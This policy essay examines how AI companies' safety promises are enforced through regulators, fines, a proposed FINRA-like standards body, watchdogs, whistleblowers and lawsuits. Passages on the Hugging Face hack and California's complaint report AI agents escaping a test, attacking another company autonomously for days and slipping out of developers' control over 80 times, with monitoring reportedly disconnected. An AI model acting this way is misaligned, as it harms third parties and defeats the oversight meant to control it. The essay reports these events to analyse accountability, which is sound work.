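Britain's medicines authority took about a year to complete the average case from 2024. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by how long a skilled person would need, and counts tasks that a model completes half the time. If the trend continues, over t months the length grows by a factor of

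2^(t / 3.6)

| Procedure | Time | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report in New York or Illinois | 72 hours | 1.02 times |
| Incident report in California | 15 days | 1.1 times |
| UK medicines ruling, complaints from 2004 | 11.8 weeks | 1.7 times |
| UK medicines ruling, complaints from 2025, completed cases only | 33.8 weeks | 4.5 times |
| UK medicines ruling, complaints from 2024 | 52.2 weeks | 10.1 times |
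| UK medicines ruling, complaints from 2023 | 60.4 weeks | 14.5 times |

Suppose someone complains about the best available model when it can complete ten-hour tasks. At the 2024 speed, the ruling would arrive when the best models could complete tasks of about 100 hours. The company might have stopped selling the original model by then, in which case an order to withdraw it would achieve nothing.

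METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and a tenfold increase in their length doesn't mean models become ten times as dangerous. The trend may also slow, but even if the doubling time were twice as long, task length would more than triple in a year.

Regulators therefore need powers they can use before a final ruling. Sweden requires drug companies to comply with its examiner's decision at once, even if they appeal. An AI regulator could have a similar power to restrict a model for perhaps 30 days while it investigates. It might order the company to limit the model to existing customers, disable the capability in question, or stop using the model to build its successor. The order should lapse unless the regulator justifies it to a judge or an appeal panel, because a mistaken order would be expensive for the company and help its competitors.

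The American government has already stopped a model quickly, without any such procedure. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that informal negotiations ended both restrictions. But a company facing an improvised order doesn't know which rule it broke or how to appeal.

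The effect of a review also depends on what happens when the reviewer runs out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore approve models by default. Barring release until testing is finished would protect the public better, but the same staff shortage could then delay harmless products.

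### Fines and company revenue

Drug companies in Britain kept breaking their code when the charges came to about 0.005% of medicine sales. The maximum fines in American AI law are of a similar size for a large developer. The table shows the highest fine for a single violation at three levels of revenue. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $350 billion in revenue for 2024, so the last row is close to a real case:

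| Annual revenue | California | New York or Illinois, repeat violation | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1 million (0.2%) | $3 million (0.6%) | €15 million |
| $10 billion | $1 million (0.01%) | $3 million (0.03%) | $300 million (3%) |
| $350 billion | $1 million (0.0003%) | $3 million (0.0009%) | $10.5 billion (3%) |

At that rate Alphabet earns $1 million in revenue about every 90 seconds.

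In the deterrence condition, a company complies when G < p × (F + R), where G is the gain from a violation, p is the chance of detection, F is the fine and R is the reputational loss. Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue can gain $50 million by skipping a safety test and releasing its model early. California's maximum fine for that violation is $1 million, so even if detection were certain, the company would comply only if it expected more than $49 million in reputational losses. The European maximum for a company of that size is $300 million, so a chance of detection above one in six would be enough even without any reputational loss.

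These comparisons use maximum fines, and the Commission could impose far smaller ones. California can also fine a company for several violations, so the total might be higher. Still, the American fines are so low that a large company would hardly notice them, and the main deterrents would be publicity and the cost of a lawsuit.

A regulator can also impose conditions, which don't become trivial as a company grows. Novo Nordisk had to accept repeated audits and pre-vetting of its material before it could rejoin the British trade association. Thomas suggests similar measures for AI, such as extra tests for a borderline model and stricter monitoring of repeat offenders. A regulator would need the power to stop a release for the most serious breaches, because losing months of sales to a rival may cost a company much more than any likely fine.

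### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, enforcement has barely begun. California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026.

The summer's incidents fell outside California's rules. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack* (Whitford, 2026) reports that 15 Republican attorneys general opened an inquiry into the hack.

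The class action against OpenAI over the same hack relies mainly on a computer fraud law, but Duball notes that it also invokes SB 53. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI can't escape responsibility by saying its models acted autonomously. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, so private plaintiffs must base their claim on another law. If the court accepts their use of SB 53, a company's published framework could become evidence in ordinary lawsuits, where damages can be much larger than the statutory fines.

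### A standards body modelled on FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that would test frontier models. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under his plan, industry would pay for the new body, and its independent experts would develop tests with government agencies and national laboratories, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, helped develop a similar plan, which the White House was reviewing that month.

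FINRA's most important feature for this purpose is compulsory membership, because a stockbroker can't realistically escape a heavy penalty by resigning, as a company can from a voluntary trade association. Cato Institute (2026) points out that bodies like FINRA can investigate members, fine them and exclude them from the market. If every frontier developer had to belong to one such body, it could inspect them all, as INPO does with nuclear plants, and no developer could choose a more lenient inspector.

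Thomas, who proposed a body of this kind in April, has worked out the design in most detail. Independent members would hold a majority on the board, as they do at FINRA, which currently has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. A new independent member would need the support of both the independent and the industry members, so neither group could fill the board with allies. Every rule would need approval from the government supervisor, which could also demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the body's answer was inadequate. This would make the threat of government rules permanent. Cigarette makers wrote their code under a similar threat, but it faded once Congress had delayed the government's rule.

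Enforcement is the least developed part of the proposals, as Thomas acknowledges. He proposes that separate staff audit developers, starting with the selection of training data, and test models meant only for internal use. Members could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

The choice of supervisor is also difficult. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such bodies. But the SEC lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge tests for hacking or biological weapons. Thomas would build a new supervisor around CAISI, which has the expertise but would need an act of Congress to gain the legal powers.

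Companies could start a voluntary version sooner. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body in September, before they signed an accord that lets each company hire its own auditor. A voluntary body could at least develop common tests. But until membership became compulsory, a company that disliked a ruling could leave.

### Amodei's outline for a law

Amodei's November essay asks Congress for more than the accord provides. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the five principles:

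1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Evaluators embedded in each company would check its safety practices.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Companies might have to wait before using a much more capable model to develop the next one.
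5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle would add a sanction that all three sets of AI commitments lack. It would also apply to internal models, which caused much of the trouble in 2026. Amodei wants a law because a single unsafe company could endanger everyone, and a voluntary code can't bind a company that declines to sign.

The waiting period would also give evaluators time to work. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days, whereas Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Ninety days is slightly longer than Britain's medicines authority took to handle an average case in 2004 but far less than it takes now, so a long wait would not help much without a fast evaluator.

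Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained and reported on in October, was more cautious. It would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe. Officials may find imminence hard to prove until it is too late to act. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei's essay says a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes this passage and agrees with it. He also agrees with Amodei that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. The essay states principles and commits Anthropic to little, so the next version of the bill will be a better guide to what the company wants.

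David Karpf, a critic of the industry, thinks Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. He also objects to comparing a company's voluntary monitors with banking regulators, who have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf was responding to Amodei's first essay, from September. The November outline addresses part of his criticism by giving the government the power to block models.

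Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate. Unless enough Republicans do, state laws and private lawsuits will probably remain the main legal backing for AI commitments in the United States.

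### Cost, incumbents, capture and flexibility

Good auditors would be expensive. Thomas uses a benchmark of about $1 million a year per engineer. A team of 20 would cost $20 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion but 4% for one at the $500 million threshold. A levy on computing power, which Thomas recommends, would spread the cost according to use. The state laws already spare smaller companies most of the burden. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier developers to assess, a government team might be faster than a new industry of private assessors.

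Large companies may welcome rules that keep out new competitors. An expert told Fortune (2026) in August that OpenAI's request for a tougher SB 53 could help it preserve its lead by hindering others. That motive is a reason not to let incumbents decide who has to follow the rule, though it doesn't make the rule bad. Under Thomas's plan, the government supervisor would set the membership threshold. Startups that develop frontier models would be members, so that they could vote on the rules they had to obey.

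The fear that companies will capture their regulator has more support from the health record, since alcohol companies' representatives judged their own colleagues. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) notes that critics call existing financial bodies "opaque" and "unaccountable", but concludes that one may still be the best option for AI. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* responds to this fear by arguing that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal body would bring more of this into the open. That is true only if the body publishes its votes, reasons and dealings with members. An independent majority also helps little if the people in it hope to work for the developers later, so they should have to wait before taking such jobs.

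The Cato Institute has the opposite worry, that the government will gradually take over. In 1975, after experience exposed gaps in the financial bodies' work, Congress gave the SEC more power over their rules and disciplinary decisions. Cato accepts that some of this was justified. The episode is fairly reassuring for anyone worried about weak enforcement, because someone was able to step in, whereas nobody could when the cigarette companies let enforcement of their code lapse.

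Rules can also go out of date. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought it did not suit the pace of technological change. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that for a technology that changes this fast, compulsory transparency is a better starting point than detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says that governments may entrench bad policies if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws, but a law will produce less evidence if it doesn't require companies to report events like the Hugging Face hack.

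Legislators can keep some flexibility by specifying in law what a company has to demonstrate and letting a regulator update the tests. For example, they could require every developer to show that outsiders can't easily use its models to make a biological weapon, without prescribing the safeguards. Companies should also remain free to exceed the standard and advertise that they do. Otherwise a common standard could end competition on safety, as Calfee thought the limits on cigarette advertising had done.

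## Watchdogs, journalists and employees

California can sue a company that ignores its own safety framework, but someone has to notice the violation first. According to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it days later.

Outsiders need four things to hold a company to a promise: conduct they can observe, a fixed standard to compare it with, funding from outside the industry, and an audience that can penalize the company. The campaigners who monitored infant formula companies had all four. They could photograph a poster in a maternity ward, compare it with the WHO code and show it to shoppers willing to buy another brand. AI watchdogs can observe much less, and their standard is often a document that the company can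 rewrite. But their audience now includes state attorneys general, who can sue.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison of AI companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer edition, published in July, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains:

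| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
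| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" means a company's plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score was only 0.02 points short of a C+.

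The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. This finding is more reliable than most of the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework. Still, the institute's staff have sometimes simplified it. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering, said Anthropic would now consider a pause only if its competitors did the same. Her description leaves out the two situations in which Anthropic still promises to delay.

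Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Five of the nine answered the survey, and the institute says it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It couldn't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. The reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment weeks before its agents escaped from a test. That domain covers how thoroughly a company tests its models, and a company can test thoroughly in an insecure environment. The index did contain one warning, OpenAI's disclosure that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use.

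The reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C means the reviewers agreed that a company was mediocre or were split between high and low grades. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published how often their two scorers agreed.

A company can also earn credit for paperwork. The ten indicators on information sharing include signing the European code of practice, reporting to the G7 and answering the institute's own survey. But dropping the information-sharing domain would lower Anthropic's score only to about 2.5 and leave the top four companies in the same order. In other domains, the reviewers sometimes considered companies' conduct as well as their documents. For example, they thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that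 stopped someone from criticising it.

The institute also campaigns for AI regulation. It launched a multimillion-dollar campaign in early 2026, and its chair, Max Tegmark, told Krishan that voluntary commitments "were never going to be enough". Low grades support that position. Companies that agree with the institute are likely to score better, because one indicator rates their approach to safety regulation and another rates whether they endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel has publicly accused OpenAI of ignoring its own rules.

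These interests don't make the grades wrong, since the institute publishes its evidence and leaves the grading to the panel. A sceptical reader should trust the documented facts more than the letter grades. The index also doesn't independently confirm Stelling and colleagues' ranking of safety frameworks, because it uses their organisation's indicators and evidence.

### Tracking one promise at a time

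Watchdogs have less to judge when they track a single promise. The Midas Project's *Seoul Tracker* checked companies against five components of the 2024 Seoul commitments, and the group announced the results nine days after the deadline. The first comprehensive study of the White House commitments, which had no deadline, took two years.

Watchdogs can best judge a company against a standard it can't change alone. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that allowed it to restructure. One condition was that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business, appoint within a year another director who did not also sit on the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year, found that the foundation had met this condition about six weeks early by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. That left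 two of its 11 directors without a seat on the company's board. The review concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not the intent. Its judgment about the intent is open to dispute, but it would be hard to deny that OpenAI met the requirement.

### A disputed breach at OpenAI

In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and treated it as "High" risk for hacking under its Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level but could not rule it out. As a precaution, according to Fortune (2026), the company withheld the access customers would have needed to automate the model at scale and reserved the most sensitive security uses for vetted professionals.

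The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had skipped other precautions. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against a High-risk model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and the watchdog saw no sign of them. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, so skipping these safeguards would also have violated California law.

OpenAI denied any breach, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. It said the safeguards applied only if a model combined High hacking ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the wording in the model's safety report. It also admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but said indirect tests and its own experts had found none. The attorney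 general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

OpenAI may have intended this reading all along, but it published the clarification alongside the model that the clarification excused. An outside judge would probably have asked for the clarification before the release, and the Midas Project also argued that it should have come first.

The Hugging Face hack in July made OpenAI's defence harder to repeat, because the agents had worked on their own for days. The hack involved two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one. Some experts thought they had reached the framework's "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked about this for a second Fortune article that month. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought the models met the definition of "Critical"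 on a plain reading. But he conceded that the definition was open to dispute, because it refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones used in the hack might not have been severe enough.

The watchdog's next allegation was much easier to check. In May OpenAI had published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it met legal requirements. It said there that it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had since released three models without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with the law and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had tested the models under that framework, but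 the Midas Project pointed out that the framework doesn't assess loss of control.

OpenAI could still argue that it assigned the tiers privately, or that the policy did not require it to publish them. But anyone can see that the tiers are missing without measuring a model's autonomy.

The Midas Project got press coverage within days of the model's release, but more than nine months later no authority appears to have ruled on either allegation. California did sue OpenAI on 16 November, over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards, but its title page cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer, according to the Wall Street Journal (Wells 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the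 Public*).

### What employees can reveal

Employees can see conduct inside a company that watchdogs have to infer. The company emails that the New York Times reported in September showed OpenAI executives pressing for faster testing before the hack, which no one could have learned from OpenAI's published policies. Emails also include dates and names, which makes them harder for a company to dismiss than a former employee's recollection.

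Such accounts have already reached officials with legal power. In a letter to OpenAI on 4 August, state attorneys general (2026) quoted reports that monitoring systems "had been disconnected" in earlier tests and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. The claim about employees came from four people familiar with the company's training practices.

Resignations draw attention but usually provide less evidence. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI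 Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Robinson's criticism deserves particular weight because outsiders rely on those reports to judge whether OpenAI keeps its promises. But a broken culture doesn't in itself breach any particular rule, and a court or regulator would need to know which test the company skipped and when.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urges more employees to leave. Departures may embarrass a company and slow it down, but they also remove the employees most likely to notice and object to a breach.

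A joint letter protects its signatories better, since a company can hardly dismiss hundreds of people at once. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter is good evidence that worry is widespread inside the companies, but it doesn't show that any company broke a promise.

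### Protection for whistleblowers

California's SB 53 forbids large developers to punish employees for reporting serious dangers or breaches of the law, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate. The law doesn't list journalists, so an engineer who sends internal emails to a newspaper may have to rely on other laws for protection.

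Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy when the institute compiled its index. The better policies offered anonymous channels and covered breaches of the safety framework, but even these companies scored at or near zero on some measures of how they handle reports, such as investigation standards. Anonymity seems to encourage reports, since drug company employees complained to Britain's medicines authority, which allows anonymous complaints, but not to its Swedish counterpart, which usually doesn't. But an anonymous employee is easier to identify when only five people know that a test was skipped.

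Confidentiality agreements stop some former employees from speaking. In 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI abandoned the practice after the report.

Owning shares in the company discourages employees from disclosing breaches even without such an agreement. An engineer with $4 million of shares in her employer would lose $400,000 if she reported a breach and the news cut the share price by 10%, even if nobody retaliated. A law against retaliation doesn't remove that loss, though a reward paid out of the company's fine could offset it.

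### Customers, investors and insurers

The Nestlé boycott worked partly because shoppers could easily buy another brand. Users can switch chatbots just as easily, but much of an AI company's revenue comes from businesses. If consumers supply 30% of a company's revenue and one subscriber in ten cancels, the company loses 3%. Free users who leave may even save the company money. Boycotters also need a better alternative, and a customer who left OpenAI for xAI would be moving from a company graded C to one graded F.

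Business customers have more leverage because they negotiate contracts. A bank could refuse to renew unless the developer showed it the external auditor's verdict, which the September accord doesn't require anyone to publish. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presents the index as a benchmark for business buyers but notes that it isn't an audit. Businesses will probably press hardest about harm to themselves, such as leaked data or an agent that deletes files, because they have less reason to ask about dangers like biological weapons.

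Governments could use their purchases to protect the wider public. OpenAI's June proposal for a federal framework includes a "procurement gate", which would make meeting safety requirements a condition of selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that the proposal's main requirements depend on steps it doesn't state. A procurement gate can't work until officials have comparable test results to base it on.

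A government can also use its purchasing power to penalize a company for keeping a promise. Krishan reports that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract in February 2026 after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its models. The company kept its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

Investors have more influence while a company is preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic and OpenAI are. They can ask about lawsuits, missed audits and unexplained changes to safety policies, and a company that misleads them risks being sued. But investors profit when a company releases its models early, so they will mainly care about breaches that are likely to become expensive. Insurers also care about expensive breaches and could refuse cover to a developer that fails an audit, as the nuclear industry's mutual insurer does with plants that don't belong to INPO. To set a sensible premium, they would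 need better data on incidents than AI companies now publish.

### Courts and a complaints panel

Lawsuits are currently the strongest tool outsiders have. California's unfair competition law covers misleading business practices, so a company that advertises safeguards it doesn't use may be liable even if it adopted them voluntarily. Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under this law on 12 November, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They want a court order halting further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A court may well be reluctant to grant that, but ordering the companies to follow their published safety policies would be a smaller step.

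Even a lawsuit that fails can make internal documents public, as the tobacco cases did. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 groups, used evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI to ask California's attorney general to revisit the restructuring deal. The attorney general has had trouble getting documents himself. In his complaint, he says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

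An independent complaints panel would be faster than a court. It could be modelled on the Australian alcohol review board, though that board was easy to dismiss because it upheld almost every complaint under a code it had partly written. An AI panel should therefore judge a company only against the company's published promises, and publish the complaints it rejects as well as those it upholds.

The February dispute would have suited such a panel. OpenAI's framework and the model's safety report were both public, so a few reviewers could have decided within weeks whether the safeguards depended on long-range autonomy. Without access to the model, they could not have determined whether it had that autonomy. The panel could not have fined anyone, but a reasoned ruling would have been more useful to business customers and the attorney general than two conflicting press statements.

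### Who pays the watchdogs

Few people outside AI companies have both the expertise to check them and the money to do it full time. Some of that money comes from people with ties to the industry. Crozier (2026) reported in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic support organisations that warn about AI. These donors are separate from the company and may simply share the groups' concerns. But a group with such backers has a reason to go easier on Anthropic than on OpenAI, and readers can't take that into account unless the group names its donors.

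A watchdog's record helps to show whether it favours some companies over others. The Midas Project has made repeated accusations against OpenAI, but it also reported that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website.

A lack of staff may damage watchdogs' work more than bias does. Zach Stein-Perlman created two of the most detailed trackers, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims. In July 2026, the institute's index noted that neither had been updated since the previous September. Anthropic had since withdrawn its pledge to pause, and an outdated score can make a company look better than its current policy justifies.
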